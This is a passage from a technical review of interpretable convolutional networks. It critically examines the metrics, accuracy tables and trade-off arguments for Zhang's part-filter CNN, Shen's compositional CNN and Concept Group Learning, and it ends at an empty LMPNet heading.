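Shen, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks*, retested the interpretable CNN while evaluating their own design, which groups similar filters. They added tests on photographs of faces and on two architectures that Zhang and colleagues had not tested, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121. The retest is not independent, because Quanshi Zhang is also the corresponding author of this paper.

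Shen and colleagues replaced the earlier measures, which they considered suitable only for compact parts of objects with a stable structure. Their first new measure, inconsistency, uses the share $P_j$ of a filter's active pixels that fall on concept $j$ across all the test images:

$$P_j = \frac{\sum_I |S^I \cap G_j^I|}{\sum_I |S^I|}, \qquad H = -\sum_j P_j \log P_j$$

Here $S^I$ is the filter's active region in image $I$, and $G_j^I$ is the area that people marked as concept $j$. For cats, the concepts are the head with the neck, the torso with the tail, the legs, and the background. The entropy $H$ is zero if the whole region always falls on one concept.

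Unlike location instability, this measure includes a filter's weaker responses if they exceed the threshold. But it does not always separate clean filters from mixed ones. A filter with 80 percent of its pixels on the head and 10 percent each on the torso and background has an inconsistency of 0.64, while one divided equally between the head and legs has 0.69, which is only slightly worse. A filter that responds only to the background gets a perfect score of zero, even though it doesn't represent an object part. This is intended, because the design allows background filters.

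The second measure, diversity, is the share of image pixels covered by the active regions of at least a fifth of the filters. Despite its name, it does not count different parts. If ten equal groups of filters covered ten separate parts of a cat, at most a tenth of the filters would cover any one pixel, and diversity would be zero.

Both measures depend on the threshold for counting a response as active. A lower threshold enlarges the active regions, which tends to increase both diversity and inconsistency. Shen and colleagues therefore vary the threshold and plot one measure against the other. At equal diversity, the interpretable CNN was less consistent than their new design. Its active regions also covered less of the image and were sometimes too small to reach high diversity. Shen and colleagues describe them as "ball-like areas", as would be expected from the diamond-shaped templates.

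Shen and colleagues also found that ordinary networks were hardly more consistent than a baseline made by shuffling feature maps between images. This is hard to reconcile with the studies that found individual filters for heads, wheels or torsos in ordinary networks. The difference may come from averaging over all filters, since a few good part detectors barely change the average. Shuffling also preserves where responses usually occur, so when animals appear in similar positions across photographs, a shuffled map can still fall on the correct part.

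The face data provide little evidence about parts. In the Helen collection, Shen and colleagues merged the skin, eyebrows, eyes, nose, lips and inner mouth into a single face concept, and the only other concepts were hair and background. A filter that switches between the eyes and the mouth would therefore count as perfectly consistent. In the new architectures, feature maps can mix the outputs of several filters, so the results do not describe single filters.

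The choice of photographs also limits how far the results apply. Most of the evidence comes from photographs of animals, and the single-category tests used cropped images, which make the object much easier to find. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Shen and colleagues tested medical images, which may break the method's assumptions by showing several lesions or a diffuse change with no compact part.

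## Controlled comparisons of accuracy

Zhang and colleagues also report how accurately the paired networks classified photographs. The interpretable CNN was less accurate in every task with one animal and more accurate in every task with several. Each cell below gives the ordinary network's accuracy, then the interpretable network's, in percent, with the difference in brackets. A dash means there is no published result.

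| Task | AlexNet | VGG-M | VGG-S | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One animal, ILSVRC | 96.28 → 95.38 (−0.90) | 97.34 → 95.77 (−1.57) | 97.62 → 95.64 (−1.98) | 98.58 → 96.67 (−1.91) |
| One animal, VOC Part | 95.40 → 93.93 (−1.47) | 96.82 → 94.17 (−2.65) | 97.74 → 95.47 (−2.27) | 98.66 → 95.39 (−3.27) |
| Birds, CUB-200-2011 | 95.59 → 95.35 (−0.24) | 97.34 → 96.03 (−1.31) | 97.24 → 95.82 (−1.42) | 98.91 → 96.51 (−2.40) |
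| Thirty animals, ILSVRC, logistic | – | 96.73 → 97.99 (+1.26) | 96.98 → 98.72 (+1.74) | – |
| Six animals, VOC Part, logistic | – | 93.88 → 96.19 (+2.31) | 94.05 → 96.78 (+2.73) | 97.97 → 98.50 (+0.53) |
| Six animals, VOC Part, softmax | – | 81.93 → 88.03 (+6.10) | 78.15 → 86.13 (+7.98) | 89.71 → 91.60 (+1.89) |

### The cost with one animal

In the twelve comparisons with one animal, the constraint lowers accuracy by an average of 1.8 percentage points. The ordinary networks made few mistakes, so even a small drop in accuracy can multiply the error rate. The error rate of VGG-16 more than tripled on both VOC Part, from 1.34 to 4.61 percent, and birds, from 1.09 to 3.49 percent. AlexNet, which made more mistakes without the constraint, went only from 4.41 to 4.65 percent on birds.

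The more accurate ordinary networks tended to lose more accuracy under the constraint. Averaged over the three collections, accuracy fell by 0.9 points for AlexNet, 1.8 for VGG-M, 1.9 for VGG-S and 2.5 for VGG-16. This narrowed the differences between the four architectures. On VOC Part, the ordinary networks differed by up to 3.3 points and the interpretable ones by only 1.5. The constraint removed VGG-16's whole advantage over an ordinary AlexNet there, lowering its accuracy to 95.39 percent, compared with AlexNet's 95.40.

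The drop in accuracy does not track the gain in part interpretability. On VOC Part, AlexNet's part interpretability rose by 0.31 and its accuracy fell by 1.5 points, while VGG-S's part interpretability rose by 0.13 and its accuracy fell by 2.3 points.

Zhang and colleagues do not report how much accuracy varies between training runs. Each ILSVRC figure covers thirty animals, with a separate network for each, which should even out much of the chance variation, but each CUB figure comes from a single task. AlexNet's 0.24-point drop on birds could easily be chance, but chance could not easily explain why accuracy fell in all twelve comparisons, even allowing for the architectures and photographs they share.

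### The gain with several animals

The gains range from 0.53 to 7.98 points, but much of that range comes from measuring accuracy differently for the two losses. With softmax, the network chooses one animal per photograph and is either right or wrong. With the logistic loss, the network gives a yes-or-no answer for each of six animals, and Zhang and colleagues report the average accuracy of those answers. A network that mistakes a cat for a dog gets the cat and dog answers wrong and the other four right.

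With six animals, one point of softmax accuracy therefore corresponds to about a third of a point of logistic accuracy. Multiplying the logistic gains by three gives 6.9 points for VGG-M, 8.2 for VGG-S and 1.6 for VGG-16, close to the softmax gains of 6.1, 8.0 and 1.9. VGG-16 improved least under both losses.

With thirty animals, the ordinary networks scored only slightly better than a program that answers "no" to every question. Such a program is wrong only about the animal in the photograph, so it gets 29 of 30 answers right, or 96.67 percent. The ordinary VGG-M scored 96.73 percent and VGG-S 96.98 percent.

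| Network, thirty animals | Wrong answers per photograph, ordinary | Wrong answers per photograph, interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| Always "no" | 1.00 | – |
| VGG-M | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| VGG-S | 0.91 | 0.38 |

An ordinary VGG-M might still have ranked the correct animal first while giving it a probability below one half, which would count as a "no". It could then be much better at telling the animals apart than its score indicates. Zhang and colleagues might also have weighted the "yes" and "no" answers differently from the plain average they describe. But if they used the plain average, the two comparisons on thirty animals mostly show that the interpretable networks learned to output "yes" more often when "yes" was correct, and are weak evidence that part filters improve a good classifier.

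The six-animal results do not have this problem, because always answering "no" would score only 83.3 percent. Still, some of the ordinary networks look weak. The ordinary VGG-S chose the wrong animal in 22 percent of photographs, although it had started from pretrained weights. With softmax, it was 3.8 points less accurate than VGG-M, but with the logistic loss it was slightly more accurate. VGG-S may have needed different training settings, since its ranking depended so much on the loss.

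### Possible reasons for the reversal

In an early version of their paper, Zhang and colleagues suggest that clarifying the filters in the first passes through the training images made later learning easier. The longer version repeats the accuracy figures without this explanation. The explanation is reasonable for a network that has to divide 512 filters among six animals, since each filter gets an early push towards one of them. But filters get the same early push when there is only one animal, and accuracy fell in that case. The two versions also give the part loss different weights in later passes yet report identical accuracies, so it is unclear how strongly the loss acted in those passes. Removing the part loss after the first few passes and plotting accuracy over time would test the explanation directly.

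#### The extra layer

In every accuracy comparison, the interpretable CNN has one more convolutional layer than the ordinary network. Zhang and colleagues trained deeper ordinary networks on the six VOC Part animals with both losses for their tests of location instability, but they do not report the accuracy of those networks.

The extra layer could raise accuracy by letting the network combine parts over a larger region, which might help to tell a cat from a dog. It could also lower accuracy, because it starts with random weights and sits between the pretrained filters and the fully connected layers, where it could spoil useful features before it has learned anything. Without the missing figures, we can't rule out that some of the gain with six animals came from depth, or that some of the loss of accuracy with one animal came from a layer that hadn't finished learning.

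#### Fitting the training images too closely

A network with many weights and few training images can fit accidental details of those images, which makes it less accurate on new ones. Regularisation is any change to training that limits this. VGG-16 is vulnerable because its first fully connected layer has about 103 million weights, all trained from scratch in these experiments. The mask sets most of that layer's inputs to zero, so the layer has fewer details to fit.

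Regularisation would explain why the weaker networks gained most with six animals. VGG-S and VGG-M improved by 8.0 and 6.1 points with softmax, compared with 1.9 for VGG-16. However, the same pattern can arise by chance. If an ordinary network happens to do badly in one training run, the constrained network appears to gain a lot.

On the VOC Part animals, the constraint lowered accuracy when the network classified them one at a time and raised it when the network had to choose among all six. A shortage of images can't explain this reversal alone, because both results come from the same animals. Choosing among six is harder, so an ordinary network may rely more on accidental details in that task. Training networks with and without the constraint on a quarter, half and all of the photographs would show whether the gain shrinks as the number of images grows.

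#### Evidence that a photograph shows something else

Another possible explanation follows from how the mask works. An ordinary network deciding whether a photograph shows a cat can use filters that respond to wheels, windows or water, because these are evidence against a cat. A part filter has to represent one part of one category, and the things that are not cats have no part in common. If nearly all of the filters represent parts of the cat, the network can recognise other photographs only when those filters respond weakly or in odd places.

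The mask makes it harder to rule out a cat from weak cat-filter responses, because each cat filter passes on a patch of its response even when the photograph shows a car. When the network has to distinguish six animals, the dog filters' responses also provide evidence against a cat, so the network needs to rely less on weak responses from the cat filters.

This would explain both directions of the result, but nobody has tested it on these networks. One test would be to leave some filters in the top layers unconstrained. If the drop in accuracy with one animal disappeared, and those filters responded to the negative images, that would support the explanation.

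#### Cropped and uncropped photographs

The positive and negative images in the single-animal tasks may also differ in framing. Zhang and colleagues cropped the target animals, but describe the negative examples only as images of other categories. If they left the negatives uncropped, an animal that fills the frame would suggest a positive image. An ordinary network could detect the cropping from the overall layout or from the blur of an enlarged crop, which would be harder with compact part filters.

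In that case, part of the measured drop in accuracy would come from losing a shortcut that doesn't help outside the experiment. Cropping the negative examples in the same way would show whether this is so.

### The cost of the mask and of the part loss

Zhang and colleagues report one accuracy per architecture for a single-animal network with the mask but without the part loss. These figures are most likely for VOC Part, where they also measured location instability without the part loss for all four architectures.

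| Network | Ordinary | Mask without part loss | Mask and part loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 95.40 | 93.98 | 93.93 |
| VGG-M | 96.82 | 93.13 | 94.17 |
| VGG-S | 97.74 | 93.83 | 95.47 |
| VGG-16 | 98.66 | 97.02 | 95.39 |

On average, the mask and the extra layer together lowered accuracy by 2.7 points, and adding the part loss raised it by 0.3. In individual networks, the loss raised accuracy by 1.0 point in VGG-M and 1.6 in VGG-S, made no difference in AlexNet, and lowered accuracy by 1.6 points in VGG-16. If the figures without the loss were for ILSVRC or the bird images instead, the mask would still lower accuracy in all four networks, and the loss would still raise it in VGG-M and VGG-S and lower it in VGG-16.

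In three of the four architectures, the drop in accuracy therefore comes from the mask, the extra layer or both, not from the part loss. The mask seems the more likely cause because it deletes most of each map, but separating the two effects would require measuring the accuracy of an ordinary network with the extra layer.

VGG-16 is the exception, and it benefits least from the loss relative to the drop in accuracy. Adding the loss raised semantic purity but left the top layer's location instability almost unchanged, while accuracy fell by 1.6 points. Someone who wants stable peaks from a VGG-16 could therefore use the mask alone, but getting filters without strong second peaks also requires the loss and means accepting the lower accuracy.

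For several animals, there are no accuracy figures for networks trained without the part loss, so it is not known whether the gains in those tasks come from the mask, the loss or the extra layer.

### Single filters and the whole network

Zhang and colleagues also tested how well one filter alone can separate birds from random images. They classified an image as a bird if the strongest response in the filter's map exceeded a threshold. For each filter, they used the threshold that gave the highest accuracy, then averaged these accuracies over the filters in the top convolutional layer.

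| Network | Average single filter, ordinary | Average single filter, interpretable | Whole network, ordinary | Whole network, interpretable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 68.7 | 75.1 | 95.59 | 95.35 |
| VGG-M | 69.9 | 80.2 | 97.34 | 96.03 |
| VGG-16 | 72.1 | 82.4 | 98.91 | 96.51 |

Each filter became a better bird detector, by about ten points in VGG-M and VGG-16, but the whole network became less accurate. This can happen because a network's accuracy also depends on how different its filters are. For example, if fifteen filters are each right 72 percent of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote among them is right 97 percent of the time. If they are each right 82 percent of the time but all respond to the same head, they make the same mistakes, and the vote is right only 82 percent of the time.

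Real filters lie somewhere between these extremes. The interpretable ones seem to overlap a good deal, at least for some animals. When Zhang and colleagues labeled the filters in their cat network by object part, 88 percent represented the eyes or the nose and mouth. A classifier that depends so heavily on the face has little other evidence to use when the cat is facing away from the camera.

The test also favours part filters because it treats a strong response as meaning "bird". An ordinary filter that responds to cars helps rule out birds, but it scores badly under this rule. Zhang and colleagues chose the rule because they expected filters to learn what birds look like "instead of summarizing knowledge from random images". The test would be fairer to the ordinary network if a strong response could count for either answer, whichever gives the filter a better score.

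### Small changes that fool the network

Accuracy on ordinary photographs does not reveal how close a network is to making a mistake. An adversarial attack changes a photograph slightly, often too little for a person to notice, so that the network gives the wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues attacked the networks that separate birds from random images and measured the size of the change for each image:

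$$\text{distortion} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum (I' - I)^2}{n}}$$

Here $I$ is the original image, $I'$ the changed one, and $n$ the number of values compared. A smaller distortion means the network is easier to fool.

| Network | Ordinary | Interpretable | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-M | 0.00302 ± 0.00123 | 0.00243 ± 0.00120 | 20% |
| VGG-S | 0.00305 ± 0.00120 | 0.00266 ± 0.00133 | 13% |
| VGG-16 | 0.00293 ± 0.00128 | 0.00280 ± 0.00152 | 4% |

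The interpretable network was easier to fool in all three architectures, but neither network was hard to fool. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a distortion of 0.003 is smaller than the step between adjacent brightness levels in an ordinary image file, which has 256 levels.

All three differences are smaller than one standard deviation, so the images on which the two kinds of network fail overlap widely in distortion. The differences could still be more than chance. If the figure after each ± is the spread between images, the uncertainty of the average also depends on the number of images. With a hundred images per network, the difference for VGG-M would be more than three times its standard error, while the difference for VGG-16 would be smaller than its standard error. Zhang and colleagues do not give the number of images.

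They attribute the weaker robustness to the fact that an interpretable CNN represents object parts and ignores textures, which leaves it less evidence to use. The mask may also contribute. If a filter responds to a bird's head with 8.2 and to a reflection in the water with 8.1, a change of 0.2 can make the response to the reflection stronger. The mask then centers on the reflection and removes the response to the head. In an ordinary network, the same change would only alter the two responses slightly. Attacking a network trained with the mask but without the part loss would show how much the mask contributes.

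### General arguments about the trade-off

The arguments for and against a trade-off are more useful here than the agreement among surveys that Wan and colleagues report, because the arguments give conditions under which a part constraint should or should not reduce accuracy.

#### Training images and new images

The simplest argument for a cost concerns the training images. Let $C(w)$ be the classification loss of a network with weights $w$, and let $P(w)$ be its part loss, including its weight in the total. Suppose that $w_0$ gives the lowest possible $C$, and that $w_1$ gives the lowest possible $C + P$. Then

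$$0 \;\le\; C(w_1) - C(w_0) \;\le\; P(w_0) - P(w_1)$$

The left side holds because no weights have a lower $C$ than $w_0$. The right side holds because $w_1$ has the lowest sum. Adding the part loss therefore cannot improve the best possible fit to the training images, and it can worsen that fit by no more than it reduces the part loss.

A constrained network may still classify new images more accurately than an ordinary one, because it may learn fewer accidental details of the training images. For example, an ordinary network might classify 99 percent of its training images and 90 percent of new ones correctly, while a constrained network might reach 97 percent and 93 percent. Training also rarely finds the best possible weights, and a constraint may lead it to better ones.

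The inequality also applies only if the two networks are otherwise identical. An interpretable CNN differs from an ordinary network in its mask and extra layer as well as its part loss, so the appropriate comparison is between a network with the mask alone and one with both the mask and the part loss. In that comparison, the part loss increased accuracy in VGG-M and VGG-S. Unless this was chance, the part loss must have helped those networks to generalise or to find better weights. Their accuracy on the training images would show which.

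#### The number of filters per category

VGG-16's top layer has fewer filters than ImageNet has categories, so if each filter belongs to one category, some categories will have no filter. Zhang and colleagues expect accuracy to fall only "a bit" in such cases.

Read strictly, the constraint would lower accuracy much more than that. If each filter responded to only one of a thousand equally common categories, at most 512 categories would have a filter. The other 488 would produce no response in the layer, so the network could not tell them apart and could classify at most one of them correctly. Its accuracy could not exceed 51.3 percent. Actual accuracy could be higher because real part filters still respond to other categories, but the network would then depend on responses that the part loss is meant to remove.

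A wider layer avoids the shortage of filters but needs far more weights. Giving each of a thousand categories 17 filters, the same number per category as in the task with thirty animals, would take 17,000 filters. A 3 by 3 convolution from one such layer to another has about 2.6 billion weights, a thousand times as many as the layer that Zhang and colleagues added to VGG-16.

Categories need fewer filters if they can share them. Ten filters that can each be on or off have 1,024 combinations, enough to give each of a thousand categories its own. A shared filter can still represent a single part, such as the wheel of a car, bus or bicycle. The shortage of filters therefore comes from the rule that categories may not share parts, and limiting each filter to one part does not by itself require that rule. If superposition is common in ordinary networks, though, even shared part filters would represent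 fewer patterns than mixed ones.

The experiments with six and with thirty animals barely test this argument, since seventeen filters may be enough for one animal. Later work on class-specific filters includes tests on ImageNet itself.

#### Many equally accurate models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2019) disputes that interpretable models must be less accurate. She argues that many models usually reach nearly the same accuracy on a data set, and that if this group of models is large, it is likely to include one that people can understand. She adds that an understandable model makes errors in the data easier to find, which can lead to higher accuracy.

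In the rotation experiment by Bau and colleagues, the networks were equally accurate but differed in how clearly each filter represented a single concept. None had clearer filters than the ordinary, unrotated network.

Rudin's argument is strongest for tables of data in which each column already has a meaning, such as a person's age or number of previous arrests, because a short list of rules can use those columns directly. Pixels have no such meaning, so an image classifier first has to learn its features, and the easiest features to learn may mix several object parts. Rudin also extends the argument to images, citing networks that compare parts of a photograph with stored prototypes.

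Even if an interpretable network nearly as accurate as the ordinary one exists, training has to find it. On single animals, the interpretable VGG-16 makes three times as many mistakes as the ordinary one, so training with this loss and mask did not find such a network. A different constraint, or the same one with better settings, might find one. The results with six animals fit Rudin's view better, provided that the ordinary networks were as good as they could be.

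#### The information bottleneck

Zhang and colleagues defend part filters with the information bottleneck. With $X$ for the image, $Z$ for the feature maps and $Y$ for the category, the principle asks for feature maps that minimise

$$I(X;Z) - \gamma\, I(Z;Y)$$

where $I$ is mutual information and $\gamma$ sets how much the category counts. If part filters discard only what is irrelevant, they should not reduce accuracy.

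The two versions of the paper contradict each other about the first term. Zhang and colleagues write in the early version that a filter for a single part "maximizes" the mutual information between image and feature maps, but in the longer version that it "minimizes" this information. "Maximizes" is probably a slip, because only "minimizes" fits the principle, and Zhang and colleagues say in both versions that the network forgets irrelevant information.

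The corrected argument still has a gap. The part loss rewards a map for showing where a part is, which can amount to $\log_2 197$, or 7.6 bits, per filter, while choosing among six equally common animals takes only 2.6 bits in total. Where a cat's head appears in the photograph has almost no bearing on whether the animal is a cat, so a strict bottleneck would discard the position that the part loss rewards.

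Zhang and colleagues also do not measure how much information the feature maps keep, or whether the discarded information was irrelevant. Their results suggest that some of it was useful. They blame missing textures for the network's weaker resistance to attacks, and the interpretable networks made more mistakes than the ordinary ones in all twelve single-animal comparisons.

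## Experiments with looser part constraints

The part loss rewards only compact parts that belong to one category, and later designs loosened this rule. In the compositional CNN, groups of filters learn to respond to the same region, whatever its shape. Concept Group Learning trains similar groups in every layer without needing category labels. LMPNet still uses small, compact patterns, but it gets them by changing a pooling layer, and it ignores filters that do not become good detectors.

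### The grouping loss of the compositional CNN

Shen and colleagues divide the filters of one high layer into $K$ groups, $A_1, \dots, A_K$. Filters in the same group should respond to the same region of every image, and different groups should respond to different regions. A region can be an object part or a stretch of background, such as the sky. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (2025) describes the compositional CNN as an extension of part filters to unstructured image regions.

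The similarity of filters $i$ and $j$ is the correlation of their feature maps plus one:

$$s_{ij} = \rho_{ij} + 1$$

To calculate $\rho_{ij}$, Shen and colleagues subtract each filter's average map from its map for every training image. They then multiply the two filters' centered maps position by position, sum the products over all images, and scale the total to lie between −1 and 1. Two filters therefore correlate highly only if they respond at the same positions in the same images. Adding one to $\rho_{ij}$ keeps the similarity from being negative.

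The loss compares two sums for each group. $W_k$ adds up the similarities of all pairs in which both filters belong to group $k$. $T_k$ does the same for all pairs in which the first filter belongs to group $k$ and the second can be any filter in the layer:

$$\text{Loss} = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{W_k}{T_k}$$

Suppose a layer has four filters. Filters 1 and 2 respond to a cat's head, and filters 3 and 4 to its torso. The correlation is 0.8 within each pair and 0 between the pairs. Adding 1 to each correlation gives similarities of 1.8 and 1, and each filter has a similarity of 2 to itself. The similarities within the group of filters 1 and 2 add up to 2 + 2 + 1.8 + 1.8 = 7.6. The four combinations with filters 3 and 4 add 4, which gives 11.6 for the group's similarity to the whole layer and a ratio of 7.6/11.6 = 0.655. The other pair has the same ratio, so the loss, which is the negative sum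 of the two ratios, is −1.31.

| Grouping | Loss |
|---|---|
| {1, 2} and {3, 4} | −1.31 |
| {1} and {2, 3, 4} | −1.13 |
| {1, 3} and {2, 4} | −1.03 |

With four filters, it is easy to try all seven ways of forming two groups. With 512 filters, it is impossible, but the loss has a form for which an approximate method exists. Adding $K$ to the loss and halving the result gives

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{T_k - W_k}{T_k}$$

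where $T_k - W_k$ is the total similarity between group $k$ and the filters outside it. Spectral clustering minimises this sum. The method treats the filters as points joined by links of strength $s_{ij}$ and looks for a division that cuts as little link strength as possible. Training therefore alternates between two steps. One pass through the training images updates the network's weights while the groups stay fixed, and then spectral clustering updates the groups while the weights stay fixed.

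Training can lower the loss by making filters in a group more alike or by making the groups less alike. In the example, raising the correlation within the pairs from 0.8 to 1 improves the loss only from −1.31 to −1.33. Lowering the correlation between the pairs from 0 to −0.2 instead improves it to −1.41. This second effect is limited when there are many groups, because the average correlation between $K$ groups of identical filters cannot fall below $-1/(K-1)$, which is −0.25 for five groups and −0.07 for sixteen.

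When a network has to distinguish several categories, Shen and colleagues add a second loss based on each group's average response to each image. This loss is lower when images of the same category activate the same groups and images of different categories activate different ones. Guo and colleagues describe this network's filters as trained "in a class-agnostic manner", which is true of the grouping loss but not of the second one.

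### Consistency and coverage of the groups

Shen and colleagues tested six architectures: VGG-13, VGG-16, ResNet-18, ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and DenseNet-161. They used five groups of filters for birds, single VOC Part animals and the Helen faces. They used sixteen groups for CelebA, a larger collection of faces, and for networks that distinguish the six VOC Part animals.

At equal diversity, the compositional filters had lower inconsistency than those of ordinary networks and of the interpretable CNN. However, the diversity measure suits a layer with five groups. A pixel counts as covered if it lies in the active regions of at least a fifth of the filters, and each of five equal groups contains exactly a fifth. If the filters in a group respond to the same region, the whole region counts. The filters in an ordinary network respond to more varied regions, so fewer pixels are covered. The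 evaluation then has to lower the response threshold to reach the same diversity, which tends to raise inconsistency. Some of the advantage could therefore come from the grouping, even if the regions match object parts no better.

The curves for birds also suggest that the average filter in the two residual networks still covers more than one part, with or without the grouping loss. Shen and colleagues label the inconsistency axis at 0.90 and 1.00. A filter with its active pixels split evenly between two concepts has an inconsistency of 0.69, and one split evenly among three has 1.10.

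For six animals, the evaluation uses twelve concepts, one for each animal and one for the background around each. It does not measure parts, so a filter that responds to a cat's head in one photograph and its tail in the next gets a perfect score.

Shen and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on CelebA with eight groups and with sixteen. In their examples, the filters in the sixteen-group network represented more detailed patterns. They also compared two layers of VGG-16 and found mostly textures and local shapes in the middle layer, and parts or regions in the high one. Both comparisons rely on selected pictures, and so does their claim that filters without a meaningful pattern were "very few cases".

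### Accuracy of the compositional CNN

Each cell below gives the accuracy of the ordinary network, then that of the compositional one, in percent, with the difference in brackets.

| Network | One animal, VOC Part | Birds, CUB-200-2011 | CelebA | Six animals, VOC Part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-13 | 97.07 → 96.29 (−0.78) | 99.76 → 99.41 (−0.35) | – | 87.51 → 86.37 (−1.14) |
| VGG-16 | 98.66 → 97.12 (−1.54) | 99.86 → 99.27 (−0.59) | 90.47 → 90.70 (+0.23) | 89.71 → 87.51 (−2.20) |
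| ResNet-18 | 97.77 → 96.90 (−0.87) | 99.81 → 98.49 (−1.32) | 89.60 → 89.76 (+0.16) | – |
| ResNet-50 | 97.88 → 97.30 (−0.58) | 99.88 → 99.27 (−0.61) | 90.21 → 89.63 (−0.58) | – |
| DenseNet-121 | 98.29 → 97.52 (−0.77) | 99.92 → 98.83 (−1.09) | – | 91.28 → 91.75 (+0.47) |
| DenseNet-161 | 98.70 → 98.14 (−0.56) | 99.96 → 99.61 (−0.35) | – | 93.48 → 92.66 (−0.82) |

Accuracy fell in 16 of the 19 comparisons, usually by less than one percentage point. Shen and colleagues call the two kinds of network comparable, which fits the differences in percentage points but not always the relative change in errors. On birds, DenseNet-121's error rate rose from 0.08 to 1.17 percent, about fifteen times as many mistakes. On the Helen faces, every network scored at least 99.7 percent, so that dataset is too easy to show a difference.

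Shen and colleagues also report the interpretable CNN's accuracy in two architectures that Zhang and colleagues had not tried. In ResNet-18, the part loss and mask lowered accuracy by 4.5 points on single VOC Part animals and 2.7 on birds. In DenseNet-121, the drops were 1.7 and 0.7 points. The compositional CNN was more accurate than the interpretable one in six of eight comparisons, so removing the requirement of a compact part seems to reduce the drop in accuracy. The exceptions were DenseNet-121 on birds and VGG-16 on six animals.

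Shen and colleagues appear to have reused VGG-16 figures published by Zhang and colleagues. Both of the ordinary network's figures on VOC Part, and all but one of the interpretable CNN's figures for VGG-16, are identical to the earlier ones. Shen and colleagues added batch normalisation to their own VGG networks, so the differences for VGG-16 on VOC Part may reflect both the grouping loss and batch normalisation.

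In the other architectures, the ordinary and compositional networks still differ in more than the loss. Each compositional network started from the weights of a fully trained ordinary network and received additional training that the ordinary network did not. If the additional training helped, the constraint reduces accuracy by more than the table shows. The compositional networks also fill the border around each feature map with copies of the nearest values instead of zeros. An ordinary network with the same border and additional training would have been a better control.

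Other researchers have trained the compositional CNN on a harder bird task, telling all 200 species apart. In *Improving Network Interpretability via Explanation Consistency Evaluation* (2024), it classified 66.2 percent of the birds correctly. The paper's method gives more weight to training images whose heat maps change when a small adversarial attack alters the image. This raised accuracy to 73.4 percent, while the overlap of the heat maps with the annotated regions hardly changed, from 21.9 to 22.5 percent. On ImageNet-9, a set of nine categories with altered backgrounds, accuracy rose from 70.7 to 82.1 percent. The comparison includes no ordinary network, so it does not show how much the constraint reduces accuracy. But with the same constraint, changing the training procedure improved accuracy by far more than most of the differences in the table above.

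### Concept Group Learning

In *Learning Interpretable Concept Groups in CNNs*, Varshneya, Ledent and colleagues (2021) divide the filters in every convolutional layer into groups of equal size before training and keep these groups fixed. They object that the interpretable CNN's mask layer removes responses outright, which could limit what the network can represent. Their method, Concept Group Learning, has no mask and works only by adding terms to the loss.

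The group activation loss makes filters in a group respond to the same area. A sigmoid first turns each response, before ReLU, into a value between 0 and 1, which stands for the probability that the filter is active at that position. If $\psi_1$ and $\psi_2$ are the resulting maps of two filters, their distance is

$$D(\psi_1, \psi_2) = \frac{2\,\lVert \psi_1 - \psi_2 \rVert_1}{\lVert \psi_1 \rVert_1 + \lVert \psi_2 \rVert_1 + \lVert \psi_1 - \psi_2 \rVert_1}$$

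where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_1$ adds up the absolute values. If every value is 0 or 1, the distance equals one minus the intersection over union. For example, if two filters are each active at four positions and share three of them, they differ at two positions. The distance is then 4/(4 + 4 + 2) = 0.4, and the intersection over union is 3/5 = 0.6. Comparing all pairs of filters would take too long, so training compares a random selection of about three pairs per filter. Varshneya and colleagues also tried linking each group to the corresponding group in the next layer, but this drove the filters to zero, and they dropped it.

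The spatial loss keeps each filter's response in one area. It measures the spread of the response around its average position $c$:

$$L_s(\psi) = \frac{\sum_j \psi_j \lVert j - c \rVert^2}{\sum_j \psi_j}$$

Two equal peaks eight positions apart are each four positions from their average, so the loss is 16, compared with 0 for a single peak. Concept Group Learning therefore still favours compact responses, but it doesn't impose a fixed diamond shape. A filter may represent a part, a colour, a texture or a whole object.

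A third term replaces weight decay and adds up the norm of each group's weights, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. Ordinary weight decay uses the squares, so it becomes very weak for small weights. The norm keeps pushing an unimportant group towards zero, which leaves a few dominant groups, and its final value indicates how important a group is. Varshneya and colleagues intend this to prevent several groups from representing the same thing, such as a car. But none of the three terms compares one group with another, so two car groups can remain if both help with classification.

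#### Results on artificial and real images

In the artificial test, each image contained two shapes in different positions. Each shape was a square, circle or triangle in red, blue or green, which gives 15 concepts (three shapes, three colours and nine combinations). A small network was trained only to detect whether an image contained a square. With weight decay, the filters of its second layer represented 10 of the 15 concepts. Replacing weight decay with the group norm raised this to 12, and adding the two other losses raised it to 14. When the labels described both shapes and their colours, the network learned the concepts well even without the group norm or the other two losses.

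For real photographs, Varshneya and colleagues used the *Network Dissection* procedure to count how many distinct concepts the filters matched. The table gives the total across the five layers they measured in each network, and the number in the highest convolutional layer. Places365 is a collection of scene photographs.

| Data and network | Concepts in all measured layers | Concepts in the highest layer | Accuracy |
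|---|---|---|---|
| Places365, AlexNet | 130 → 185 | 54 → 75 | 51.14 → 50.46 (−0.68) |
| Places365, AlexNet with batch normalisation | 148 → 166 | 59 → 63 | 51.32 → 50.46 (−0.86) |
| Places365, VGG-16 | 315 → 332 | 119 → 129 | 54.91 → 54.91 (0.00) |
| ImageNet, AlexNet | 136 → 141 | 49 → 48 | 56.30 → 55.09 (−1.21) |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 259 → 266 | 89 → 83 | 71.79 → 70.55 (−1.24) |

The total number of concepts rose in all five networks, but the number in the highest layer fell in both ImageNet networks. It also fell in some lower layers, such as the second layer of AlexNet on ImageNet, where it went from 20 to 16. Only AlexNet on Places365 improved by much, and most of that gain came from the group norm, which alone raised the total from 130 to 173. The two losses that make filters in a group agree added 12 more.

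Varshneya and colleagues write that accuracy fell by less than 1 percent in each case, but by their own figures both ImageNet networks lost about 1.2 points. These two networks lost the most accuracy and gained the fewest concepts, while VGG-16 on Places365 gained 17 concepts without losing any accuracy. Other teams had trained and published the ordinary networks, so differences in training could explain changes of this size in either direction.

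Counting distinct concepts is also a strange test for a method that groups filters. If every filter in a group represented the same concept, the count could not exceed the number of groups. A layer that matches 75 concepts therefore has at least 75 groups, or some groups whose filters represent different concepts. The count does not show which, and it includes textures and whole objects, so it cannot show whether filters became better part detectors.

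### LMPNet

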